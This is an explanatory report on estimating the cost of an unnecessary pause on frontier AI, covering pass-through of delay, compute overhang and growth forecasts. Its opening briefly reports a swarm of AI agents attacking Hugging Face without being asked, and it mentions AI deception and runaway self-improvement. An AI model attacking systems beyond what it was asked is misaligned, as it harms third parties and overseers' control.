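# Estimating the cost of a mistaken pause on frontier AI development

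## What a mistaken pause is and how its cost is defined

A pause on frontier AI development is a deliberate halt, by companies or governments, to work on the most capable general-purpose AI systems. People who call for a pause often fear that AI systems will take over the work of designing better AI systems, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that capabilities will then grow faster than people can learn to control them. A pause may prevent a disaster if this fear is right, but if it is wrong, the pause still delays whatever good the systems would have done. People earn less than they would have, medicines arrive later, and some patients die waiting. Estimates of the cost of this delay differ widely, partly because of different beliefs about AI and partly because of different choices about what to count.

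The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the whole industry, including his own company, to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they can check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek terms with authoritarian ones. Amodei argues that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on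 making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

He is also optimistic about AI, which he believes could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A long pause could delay cures for other patients by a few years.

In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, and would pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department issues safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and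 President Trump has rejected even a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China.

### Slower progress, a halt to training, and a ban

Commentators call all of these proposals a pause, but they would cost very different amounts.

Amodei wants slower progress, but he writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes pacing to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level are created. One way to do this is to set thresholds. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs adopt common limits and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed much the same, with safeguards before each step up, as reported in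 *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei's follow-up essay, reviewed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Pachocki suggests defining one such limit by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much this limit would slow progress, using models whose weights anyone can download. Even when perplexity stayed the same, these models kept improving because developers refined the later stages of training. They gained capability about 52% as fast as the best open models did overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov considers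 far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Two years under the cap would then bring at least one year's worth of progress, compared with none under a complete halt.

Most people take "pause" to mean a halt to training new frontier models. In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI labs to stop for at least six months, as quoted in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Companies have made similar promises with conditions attached. Meta said it would "stop development" of systems it could not operate safely, and OpenAI and Anthropic made similar commitments, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Altman said the Hugging Face breach had already forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios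 reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Existing models normally stay in use during a halt of this kind. A hospital, for example, keeps its current diagnostic tool and loses only the better one that would have replaced it. The temporary part of the Sanders–Casar bill is also a halt, but it ends when a regulator has written its rules, so anyone estimating the halt's cost must first guess how long the rule-writing will take.

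A legal ban has no end date, so unless a legislature repeals it, the benefits of the prohibited systems are lost rather than delayed. The cost then depends heavily on the ban's wording. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill's text is broader. As Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, points out, it forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One trait is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors said in September that today's models have. On that reading, people would lose tools they already use, and the cost would begin as soon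 as the ban took effect.

Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). That is compatible with the hostile reading, since a law can spare most AI and still remove the most capable models. He has since spoken in favor of a "skinny bill" that targets only recursive self-improvement. Critics of the industry also disagree over a halt versus a ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for some years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

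Other measures fit none of these descriptions neatly. In March, Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) that would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards. Data centers run existing models as well as train new ones, so the bill would slow the spread of today's AI even if research continued.

### When a pause is mistaken

A mistaken pause, or false alarm, happens when companies or governments halt work to prevent a danger that would not have occurred even if work had continued. The definition also covers a slowdown if it is treated as a shorter halt.

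After a false alarm, society suffers only the harm of the delay, whereas after a pause that fails against a real danger, it suffers the disaster as well. A pause can fail because a rival ignores it and builds the dangerous system anyway, or because nobody can use the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about the risks of later ones. Better forecasting would reduce false alarms, while preventing failed pauses would take better enforcement and a better research plan.

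A pause that turns out to be unnecessary can still have been the right decision given the evidence at the time. Suppose a government has good evidence for a 5% chance of disaster, and a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 1%. The government should pause, even though the pause will prove unnecessary nineteen times out of twenty. Conversely, a government that pauses on a 0.1% chance has decided badly, even if the disaster was coming. A sensible decision-maker therefore expects to incur the cost of a mistaken pause fairly often, and should include it in the calculation beforehand.

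It may be hard to tell afterwards whether a pause was mistaken. If a pause ends and no disaster follows, there may never have been any danger, or researchers may have used the time well. A pause can also be partly mistaken. It might guard against a runaway acceleration that was never coming but still prevent an ordinary wave of cyberattacks, or it might last two years when six months would have been enough.

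### Why the size of the cost matters

Weather forecasters and economists use a simple rule to decide when a precaution is worth taking, known as the cost–loss rule. A fruit grower can pay an amount C to protect an orchard from frost. If frost comes and the orchard is unprotected, the grower loses L. With a probability p of frost, protection pays on average when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

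p > C / L.

For AI, C is the cost of pausing and L is the loss that the pause would prevent. Suppose the pause costs $1 trillion and the disaster would destroy $100 trillion. One should then pause if the probability of disaster is above a threshold of 1%. A tenfold error in the cost moves the threshold tenfold, to 10% if the pause really costs $10 trillion or to 0.1% if it costs $100 billion. A government that puts the probability at 3% should therefore pause if the cost is $1 trillion but carry on if it is $10 trillion.

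The rule makes two strong assumptions, that the pause always works and that it costs the same whether or not the danger is real. If the pause works only half the time, the expected benefit halves and the threshold doubles. The second assumption is doubtful because a disaster might have destroyed the benefits that the pause delays. If pausing cost nothing when the danger was real, the threshold would be C / (L + C), which lowers the 10% in the example to 9.1%. That correction is small compared with a tenfold disagreement about C.

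A bigger limitation is that someone who counts human extinction as the loss of every future generation may set L so high that the threshold is close to zero whatever the value of C. An estimate of C changes a person's decision only if it moves the threshold past the probability that person holds.

### What goes into an estimate

Every estimate starts from a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the pause. If a shortage of electricity would have held up new models for a year anyway, pausing for that year costs little. People currently disagree about which counterfactual to use. EconoTimes suggested in September that progress might be nearing a plateau because new training data and data centers were lacking, and that a pause would give the companies a convenient excuse. Later evidence suggests the opposite. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November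 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, as Reason reports. At that pace, a one-year pause would forgo about two years of progress at the earlier rate.

The gross cost of a mistaken pause is the value of everything it forgoes. The net cost subtracts any gains the pause brings even though the alarm was false. If a pause forgoes $1 trillion of output but prevents $200 billion of damage from misbehaving AI agents, its gross cost is $1 trillion and its net cost is $800 billion. Transfers do not count as gains because they leave society no better off. For example, costly safety standards might protect the leading companies from smaller competitors, as EconoTimes notes, but profits that only move from one firm to another are excluded.

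Because a pause mostly delays benefits, estimators have to decide how much timing matters. The discount rate is how much less weight they give a benefit for each year it is delayed. At 3% a year, $100 in ten years counts as about $74 today. They must also consider who gains. Utility curvature describes how quickly extra income loses value as a person gets richer. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, going from $10,000 to $20,000 a year is worth as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. The stronger the curvature, the less it matters if rich people have to wait. The same idea can apply to length of life, if an extra decade means less to someone who already expects to live for centuries.

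Policy analysts have two standard ways to value lives. The value of a statistical life is the amount of money they assign to preventing one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value is $10 million. A quality-adjusted life-year is one year of life weighted by the person's health, so ten years in health rated 0.7 count as seven. The choice makes a large difference for diseases of old age. An analyst who uses a single value of a statistical life counts the death of an 85-year-old the same as that of a 25-year-old, while one who uses quality-adjusted life-years gives the younger person's death far more weight.

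Finally, estimators disagree about whose losses count. On a person-affecting view, effects matter only if they fall on people who exist now or will exist whatever happens. On an impersonal view, the lives of people who may never exist matter too. Suppose a pause delays a cure, and an 80-year-old woman dies waiting for it. Suppose it also slows economic growth, and a million people who would have been born in a richer world never are. The woman's death is a loss on both views, but the million missing lives are a loss only on the impersonal view. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2026 model of when to build superintelligence uses a person-affecting view.

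The losses themselves fall into four kinds, which estimators measure in different units.

| Kind of loss | Usual units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Dollars, or percent of yearly output | World output is 1% lower for a year |
| Medical and scientific advances | Years of delay | A drug reaches patients 18 months later |
| Lives | Deaths, or quality-adjusted life-years | 10,000 patients die before the drug arrives |
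| Ground lost to rival states | Months of lead | A country that was 9 months ahead is now 3 months ahead |

These losses are hard to add up because some overlap and they are measured in different units. The late drug and the 10,000 deaths are the same loss, measured once in time and once in lives, and the lost wages of those who died may already be part of the fall in output. An analyst can convert deaths into dollars using a value of a statistical life. At $10 million each, 10,000 deaths come to $100 billion. But there is no standard rate for converting a month of lead into dollars. Its value depends on what the rival would do with the advantage and on who pauses. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown could leave the American lead intact.

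## How long a pause actually delays the benefits

All of these losses depend on how late the benefits of AI arrive. A one-year pause might delay the benefits by a few months or by several years, so anyone estimating these losses must first estimate the delay.

The gross cost is the gap between two paths. Let B₀(t) be the yearly value of AI's benefits at time t without the pause, and B₁(t) the yearly value with it. At a discount rate r, and counting from the start of the pause,

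cost = ∫ e^(−rt) [B₀(t) − B₁(t)] dt.

Suppose that new models would bring $100 billion of benefits in the first year, $200 billion in the second, and so on until the benefits level off at $1 trillion a year in the tenth. If a pause delays everything by a year, people receive $100 billion less in each of those ten years. That comes to $1 trillion, or about $850 billion after discounting at 3%. The loss is larger than the $100 billion that the first year would have brought because people remain a year behind until the benefits stop growing.

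Pass-through is the share of the pause's length by which a benefit actually arrives later:

delay = pass-through × length of the pause.

The example assumes a pass-through of 1. At 0.5, the same pause would delay the benefits by six months, and the loss would be about half as large. The formula also covers slowdowns. If a cap on perplexity halved the speed of progress, for example, its pass-through would be 0.5.

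### What people still gain during a pause

When companies stop training new models, people keep using the old ones, and more people start using them. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) says developers could also lightly retrain existing models, improve the software around them and run data centers more efficiently, while companies reorganized their work to make better use of AI. Guthmann asks how much growth the world would lose if the best models stayed frozen for one year or five, and complains that nobody seems to have analyzed this well.

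*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Some worked without AI, and the rest each used one of 13 models of different ages and sizes. Access to a model raised base earnings per minute by 81%, because people finished faster. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by a further 8%. At that rate, about seven years of progress would match the gain from first getting access to a model.

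Merali uses these results to project that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. If models never improved again, the same calculation would give about 9%. Nearly half of the projected gain therefore comes from models that already existed in 2025, and a pause on new models would not reduce that part.

The experiment may understate what newer models add. Expert graders gave AI-assisted work about 4.35 points out of 7 whether people had used a weak model or a strong one, although the best models scored above 6 on their own. People were apparently making good drafts worse. While this continues, a pause would deprive them of gains in speed but little improvement in quality, whereas companies that let models work alone would miss both. The participants also used simple chat windows with few tools, so the results may not carry over to AI agents that run long projects.

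A pause can improve service at first. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal would make companies use all their compute (chips, data centers and the electricity to run them) to serve customers. Engineers would also keep finding cheaper ways to run the existing models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that normally spends 50% of its compute on making models more capable, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. It assumes that the value of the service rises with the square root of the compute that customers receive, so giving them all of it immediately raises the value by about 49%. Gan's formulas imply that customers would be better off than without the pause for about 13 months. After that they would be worse off, because without the pause the company would have had much better models to offer by then.

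### Catching up afterwards

During a pause, chipmakers may keep making chips and researchers may keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, developers can use these accumulated chips and methods, known as an overhang, to move faster than they would have before.

Gan's model shows how this works. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months whether or not the company pauses. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A company that pauses for a year at the start misses a year of slow, early research and makes up for it later with much more compute. If a milestone would have arrived after t₀ years, and the pause lasts L years, the milestone arrives after t₁ years, where

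2^t₁ = 2^t₀ + 2^L − 1.

For the final milestone, t₀ is 1.5 and L is 1, so the right-hand side is 2.83 + 2 − 1 = 3.83 and t₁ is 1.94 years. The one-year pause delays the milestone by 0.44 years, or a little over five months, so the pass-through is 0.44.

These numbers are illustrative and depend heavily on how fast compute grows. An investor's forecast on the forum LessWrong, *financial costs of an ai pause*, assumes that compute grows by 63% a year at first, whereas in Gan's scenario it quadruples. The table applies Gan's formula to a one-year pause at both rates.

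| When the milestone would have arrived | Delay if compute doubles every 6 months | Delay if compute grows 63% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 12 months | 12 months |
| After 12 months | 7.0 months | 9.6 months |
| After 18 months | 5.2 months | 8.6 months |
| After 36 months | 2.0 months | 6.1 months |

Benefits that were about to arrive are delayed by the full length of the pause, while more distant ones are delayed less because developers have longer to catch up. Developers also have less time to catch up if the pause starts later. If the company in Gan's scenario pauses for a year when it is 12 months in, it reaches the final milestone about nine months late.

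Long pauses have a higher pass-through because the company cannot save more than the 18 months that the remaining work would have taken, however much compute has accumulated. A five-year pause at the start delays the final milestone by about 3.6 years, a pass-through of 0.72.

Regulators may also decide not to let companies catch up. In one policy that Gan studies, the company spends a year on safety research alone and then repeats its original path, using an eighth of its compute for research instead of half. Every milestone then arrives exactly a year late. If the company also keeps its safety spending at the usual share after that year, customers lose 51% of the value they would have received over two years, but 4.7% over five. The percentage falls because most of the five-year value comes after the best models have arrived, so the same pause can look severe or minor if an estimate doesn't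 state its time horizon.

Researchers disagree about how much of this catching up would come from chips and how much from better methods. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), compute drives most of the progress at the frontier. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, while shared improvements in methods made it only about 7.5 times more effective. Better methods helped smaller models more. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly time savings to compute and 44% to methods, but the estimate for compute is too imprecise for the split to be very reliable.

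Methods might continue to improve during a pause. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations behind two leading models and found that about half could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model.

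By contrast, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measures (on a logarithmic scale) to just two innovations, and much of the apparent progress may reflect larger training runs. If so, methods would seem to stall during a pause, although some of the missing gains would presumably appear once large runs resumed. Whether or not methods keep improving during a pause, developers will catch up much faster if the world keeps building chips.

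A large overhang also has a downside. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China agreement that holds back AI software while compute keeps growing. By 2033 there would be about 100 times as much compute as at the start. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway acceleration about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed that year, an acceleration that would have taken a year with the starting amount of compute would take about two weeks.

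Forethought points out that if a shortage of compute would have prevented a runaway acceleration, the overhang from a mistaken pause could make one possible. The pause would then create the danger that people had wrongly feared. An estimator who assumes a low pass-through because of the overhang should therefore count this added risk as a harm of the pause.

### When something else is the bottleneck

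Many benefits need more than a better model. New drugs need clinical trials, power lines need permits, and factories take years to build. These slow steps reduce pass-through only if they would have held up the benefit even without a pause, so their existence alone doesn't mean that a pause would hardly matter.

Suppose a company needs a new model and a new power line to open an automated factory. The model would be ready in 2028 and the power line in 2030. A one-year pause moves the model to 2029, but the factory still opens in 2030, so the pass-through is zero.

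Suppose a new model discovers a drug, which then spends eight years in trials. If the model arrives a year late, the trials start and finish a year late, so the pass-through is 1 however long the trials take. The pass-through falls only if drugs have to queue for trials. If hospitals can test ten drugs a year and fifty are already waiting, a year without new candidates makes little difference to patients, unless the new drugs would have been good enough to be tested ahead of those waiting.

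The same pause can therefore delay one benefit much less than another. Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A as a cautious decade in which economic growth still roughly doubles every year. That is a scenario rather than a forecast, but it shows that people can expect a long delay to superintelligence without expecting an equally long delay to growth.

### When the delay is longer than the pause

Pass-through can also exceed 1. If researchers leave for other jobs during a one-year pause and a company then needs six months to rebuild its teams, it loses eighteen months.

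Investors may also cancel data centers, which would leave developers with less compute for catching up after the pause. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that companies recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors match it, so every week of delay hurts. He adds that nobody builds $100 billion data centers to serve a handful of approved customers. Ball was writing about government limits on who may use new models, but a pause that applied to every company would be easier on developers in one respect, because no newer model would displace the ones they already sell.

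Rules that outlast a pause can delay the benefits more than the pause does. The investor's forecast in *financial costs of an ai pause* compares AI revenue with and without a two-year pause that starts in 2028. With the pause, revenue in 2029 is $1.22 trillion, about a year and a half behind where it would be without one. By 2040 it is $26 trillion, a level that revenue without the pause passes between 2034 and 2035. The delay has by then grown to about five and a half years, a pass-through of nearly 2.8 years of delay per year of pause.

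The investor assumes that regulation after the pause will hold progress to half its unregulated rate, so revenue falls further behind every year. That regulation accounts for about four of the five and a half years of delay. A government that paused for two years and then lifted all restrictions would avoid those four years.

### When a pause may never end

A temporary pause might also become permanent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) suggests two ways this could happen. People weigh immediate risks much more heavily than distant ones, so each time the restart date arrives, they may postpone it a little longer. The people in charge may also be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, and by then a new generation with the same preference may be in charge.

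Suppose a government plans a one-year pause, and there is a 5% chance that it lasts 30 years instead. The expected length is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 30 = 2.45 years.

The planned year contributes 0.95 years to this total, and the unlikely extension contributes 1.5. The extension contributes more than the planned year whenever its probability is above about 3.2%.

Pass-through differs between short and long pauses, so the general formula weights each possible length by its own:

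expected delay = sum of (probability × pass-through × length).

In Gan's scenario, the pass-through is 0.44 for a one-year pause and about 0.95 for a 30-year one. The expected delay is 0.42 years from the planned pause plus 1.43 years from a possible extension, or about 1.8 years in total. Catching up removes more than half of the planned delay but hardly any of the delay from an extension, which now accounts for more than three quarters of the total.

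Discounting makes a possible extension of the pause account for less of the expected loss. If every gain from new models arrives D years late, the loss is a fraction 1 − e^(−rD) of the gains' present value, where r is the discount rate. At a 3% rate, that is about 3% for a one-year delay, 59% for 30 years and 100% for a permanent ban. With a pass-through of 1, the pause in the example has an expected loss of 5.8%, about twice that of a pause certain to end after a year.

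The 5% is a guess, because there is no record of past AI pauses from which to calculate it, so an estimator should show the results for several values. One approach is to guess how likely each renewal is. If a pause must be renewed every year and has a 50% chance of renewal each time, its expected length is two years. With a 90% chance, it is ten years.

The kind of pause gives some indication of how long it may last. A company that gives up part of its lead will normally restart when a competitor catches up, so Bostrom considers this the least likely kind to become permanent. He sees a greater risk of permanence in a government moratorium, especially one that grows out of a popular movement against AI, and in a tightly enforced international ban, which would leave nowhere for development to continue. The AI Futures Project similarly expects the United States to gain at most about a year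 by acting alone, whereas an international agreement could last years or even decades.

Some pauses would also end early. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop while their compute keeps growing. As it grows, either country could cheat its way ahead faster, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months, or about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, from 2035 to 2040. An estimate that includes a small chance of a 30-year pause should also include the chance of an early collapse.

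### How to spot an assumed pass-through of 1

Estimators often skip this step. They multiply the cost of a year without new AI by the length of the pause and present the result as the cost of pausing. This assumes a pass-through of 1, meaning that each year of pause delays the benefits by a full year, and that assumption needs an argument.

A reader can check how much delay an estimate assumes by picking a level of benefit, finding the year in which each path reaches it, and dividing the difference by the length of the pause. If the result is 1 at every level, the estimator has probably just shifted the whole path. If it keeps rising at higher levels, as in the investor's forecast, the estimate includes a lasting slowdown as well as a pause. A reader can also check that the yearly loss from a halt to training counts only the benefits of new models, rather than all of AI's benefits.

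A pass-through of 1 is reasonable when the pause begins after the system has been built, as in Bostrom's models. There, the launch date is the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready plus whatever pause people then choose, so each year of pausing delays the launch by a year. Only the release has to wait, which leaves developers little to catch up on. A halt to training today would begin with years of development still ahead, so applying Bostrom's results to it requires a separate estimate of pass-through.

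## Estimating the economic growth lost

Economists can estimate lost growth by applying the formula for gross cost to two paths of world output, one with the AI delay and one without. The hard part is forecasting how much AI will add to growth. Some economists expect it to add less than 1% to output over a decade, while others consider growth of 30% a year possible.

### When the gain levels off

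If AI raises output by some percentage and then adds nothing further, a one-year delay costs one year of the final gain, as in the earlier example of benefits that level off at $1 trillion a year. The loss is the same however long the gain takes to build up.

Discounting lowers this total, while ordinary growth raises it, because the same percentage is worth more in a bigger economy. If the economy would grow at 3% a year without AI and the discount rate is also 3%, the two effects cancel, which leaves a simple rule:

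cost of a one-year delay = final percentage gain × today's yearly output.

The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2026 puts world output at $118.2 trillion in 2025 and forecasts $126.3 trillion for 2026. The World Bank's figure for 2025, in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, is almost the same at $118.35 trillion. These figures use market exchange rates. Adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, output in 2026 is $222.8 trillion, which raises every estimate of lost growth by about three quarters.

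It is hard to estimate how fast the economy would grow without AI. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. But the fund's economists say the AI boom is already offsetting damage from high oil and gas prices, and they assume that the boom will moderate. Treating this forecast as growth without AI would understate the loss, because the forecast already includes some of AI's contribution. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a lower rate of 1.75%, based on past growth. They add that an aging population and diminishing returns to research could lower it further.

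### From small gains to moderate ones

The best-known low estimate comes from economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which projects that AI would profitably take over about 4.6% of all work within ten years and make that work about 14.4% cheaper. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66%.

Under the rule above, a one-year delay to this gain costs 0.66% of $126.3 trillion, or about $0.8 trillion. That is about $83 billion a year for ten years, or about $100 per person in total. Acemoglu studied the United States, so this assumes that other countries would gain the same percentage.

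His method suits AI that makes existing tasks cheaper. Growiec and Prettner point out that it fails if AI outperforms people at every kind of task, or if AI also does research, because discoveries can then speed up further discoveries. The estimate also predates today's AI agents.

The estimate depends heavily on how much work AI affects. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, expects AI to augment, downgrade or eliminate about 40% of jobs worldwide over time, as Kurtenbach reports. If AI made 40% of all work 14.4% cheaper, the gain would be 5.8%, and a one-year delay would cost about $7.3 trillion. Georgieva's figure probably implies a smaller loss, since AI may affect a job without taking over most of its tasks.

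Merali projects a 20% rise in US productivity over ten years, much more than Acemoglu does, but a pause on new models would delay only about 11 percentage points of that rise. If the whole world gained as much and the gains then stopped, a one-year delay would cost 11% of a year's world output, or about $14 trillion. Counting the full 20% would wrongly give $25 trillion.

### When growth itself speeds up

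If AI permanently raises the growth rate, the gap between the two paths keeps widening. According to *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labor will make economies grow at least ten times faster. The essay compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies.

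Suppose AI adds ten percentage points to annual growth, so that the world economy grows at 13% instead of 3%. If the acceleration comes a year late, output in the first year is $12.6 trillion lower. From then on, both economies grow at 13%, but the delayed one starts from a lower level, so the gap also grows at 13% a year. It reaches $20.6 trillion in the fifth year and $37.9 trillion in the tenth. The ten-year total is $233 trillion, or $193 trillion after discounting at 3%.

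If fast growth continues, the total rises without limit as the period counted extends past ten years, because the gap grows faster than discounting shrinks it. An estimator has to decide when fast growth ends. If it lasts ten years on both paths, the delayed economy catches up in year eleven and the loss stays at $193 trillion. The rule for gains that level off gives the same figure, since ten years of growth at 13% leave output 153% higher than ten years at 3% would, and 153% of $126.3 trillion is $193 trillion.

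The table shows the cost of a one-year delay for different forecasts. It assumes that AI changes growth for ten years, after which growth returns to 3%.

| Yearly growth with AI | Extra output after ten years | Loss in the first year | Total loss, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3.07% (Acemoglu's estimate) | 0.66% | $0.08 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 4% | 10% | $1.3 trillion | $13 trillion |
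| 5% | 21% | $2.5 trillion | $27 trillion |
| 13% | 153% | $12.6 trillion | $193 trillion |
| 30% | 926% | $34 trillion | $1,170 trillion |

The highest total is about 1,400 times the lowest.

### Which growth forecasts are plausible

Official forecasters don't expect growth to accelerate soon. The IMF's January *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) forecast growth of 3.3% in 2026 and 3.2% in 2027, and named investment in technology, including AI, as one reason growth was holding up. The IMF's October forecasts are also close to 3%. But these forecasts end in 2027, so they can't rule out much faster growth in the 2030s.

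Forecasts of explosive growth usually cover a longer period. Houlden, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, cites Davidson's tentative 2021 estimate of a 30% chance that growth will exceed 30% a year for at least ten years at some point before 2100. Someone could accept that estimate and still think a pause in 2027 would delay very little growth in the next decade.

Growiec and Prettner explain how such growth could happen. Today, a company that buys more machines still needs people to run them, and the number of people grows slowly. If machines could do every task, including research and management, owners could expand production just by building more computers and robots. Output could then grow about as fast as the world's stock of computing power, or 20–30% a year by their estimate, which is based on past improvements in chips. They assume that shortages of energy and other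 inputs won't slow this growth.

If even a few essential tasks still need people, those tasks limit growth. The economists count high-level decisions as essential tasks, so growth in their model explodes only if AI takes over these decisions. Anyone who estimates that a mistaken pause would forgo 30% growth is therefore assuming that people would have handed over control and that AI would have used it well. If the pause was a mistake because people would have stayed in charge, growth in the model would be slower, and the pause would sacrifice less of it.

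Even a small chance of explosive growth can dominate an average. Suppose an economist gives a 90% probability to Acemoglu's estimate, 9% to ten years of growth at 5%, and 1% to ten years at 30%. The expected cost of a one-year delay is then

0.90 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 27 + 0.01 × 1,170 ≈ $15 trillion.

Almost $12 trillion of that comes from the scenario with a 1% probability. People would also be richest in that scenario, so the result depends heavily on the value of extra money to people who are already rich.

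### How utility curvature shrinks the loss

The dollar totals give a dollar the same value whether people are as rich as today or ten times richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, instead uses a standard formula for the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from a year of life:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

Here c is yearly consumption as a multiple of today's, γ (gamma) is the curvature, and ū is a constant that sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

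Jones sets ū from the value of a statistical life, which is about $10 million for a 40-year-old American. If that person has 40 years left, each year is worth around $250,000, or about six times average yearly consumption. The table shows how many years of today's consumption a year of life is worth at higher levels of consumption.

| Consumption | γ = 1 (log utility) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
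| Today's level | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice today's | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Ten times today's | 8.3 | 6.9 | Just under 6.5 |
| A hundred times today's | 10.6 | 6.99 | Just under 6.5 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 7 | 6.5 |

If γ is 2, unlimited wealth would make a year of life only one sixth more valuable than it is today. Half of that gain would come from the first doubling of consumption.

The formulas in Jones's paper can be used to calculate the cost of a delay, though the paper doesn't do so. Suppose AI poses no danger and raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. Jones gives each year 2% less weight than the one before, partly because people prefer benefits sooner and partly because some will have died by then.

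With a γ of 2, utility falls short of its ceiling by 1/c. Without AI, growth shrinks this shortfall by 2% a year and discounting shrinks it by another 2%, so the shortfalls of all future years add up to 1/0.04, or 25 years of today's consumption. With AI, growth shrinks it by 10% a year instead, and the total is 1/0.12, or 8.3 years. Having AI is therefore worth 25 − 8.3 = 16.7 years of today's consumption, compared with never having it.

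If AI arrives a year late, its benefit counts about 2% less because of discounting and another 2% less because people will already be richer. Together, these reduce the benefit by 3.9%, or 0.65 of the 16.7 years of today's consumption. The next table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Growth with AI | Cost of a one-year delay, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 4.0 years of today's consumption | 0.65 | 0.35 |
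| 30% a year | 13.9 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Unlimited wealth at once | No limit | 0.98 | 0.49 |

If people consume about three quarters of world output, a year of consumption is worth roughly $95 trillion. A one-year delay to 10% growth would then cost about $375 trillion with log utility, $62 trillion with a γ of 2 and $33 trillion with a γ of 3. Once γ is 2 or more, the cost is nearly the same whether AI would bring growth of 10%, 30% or more.

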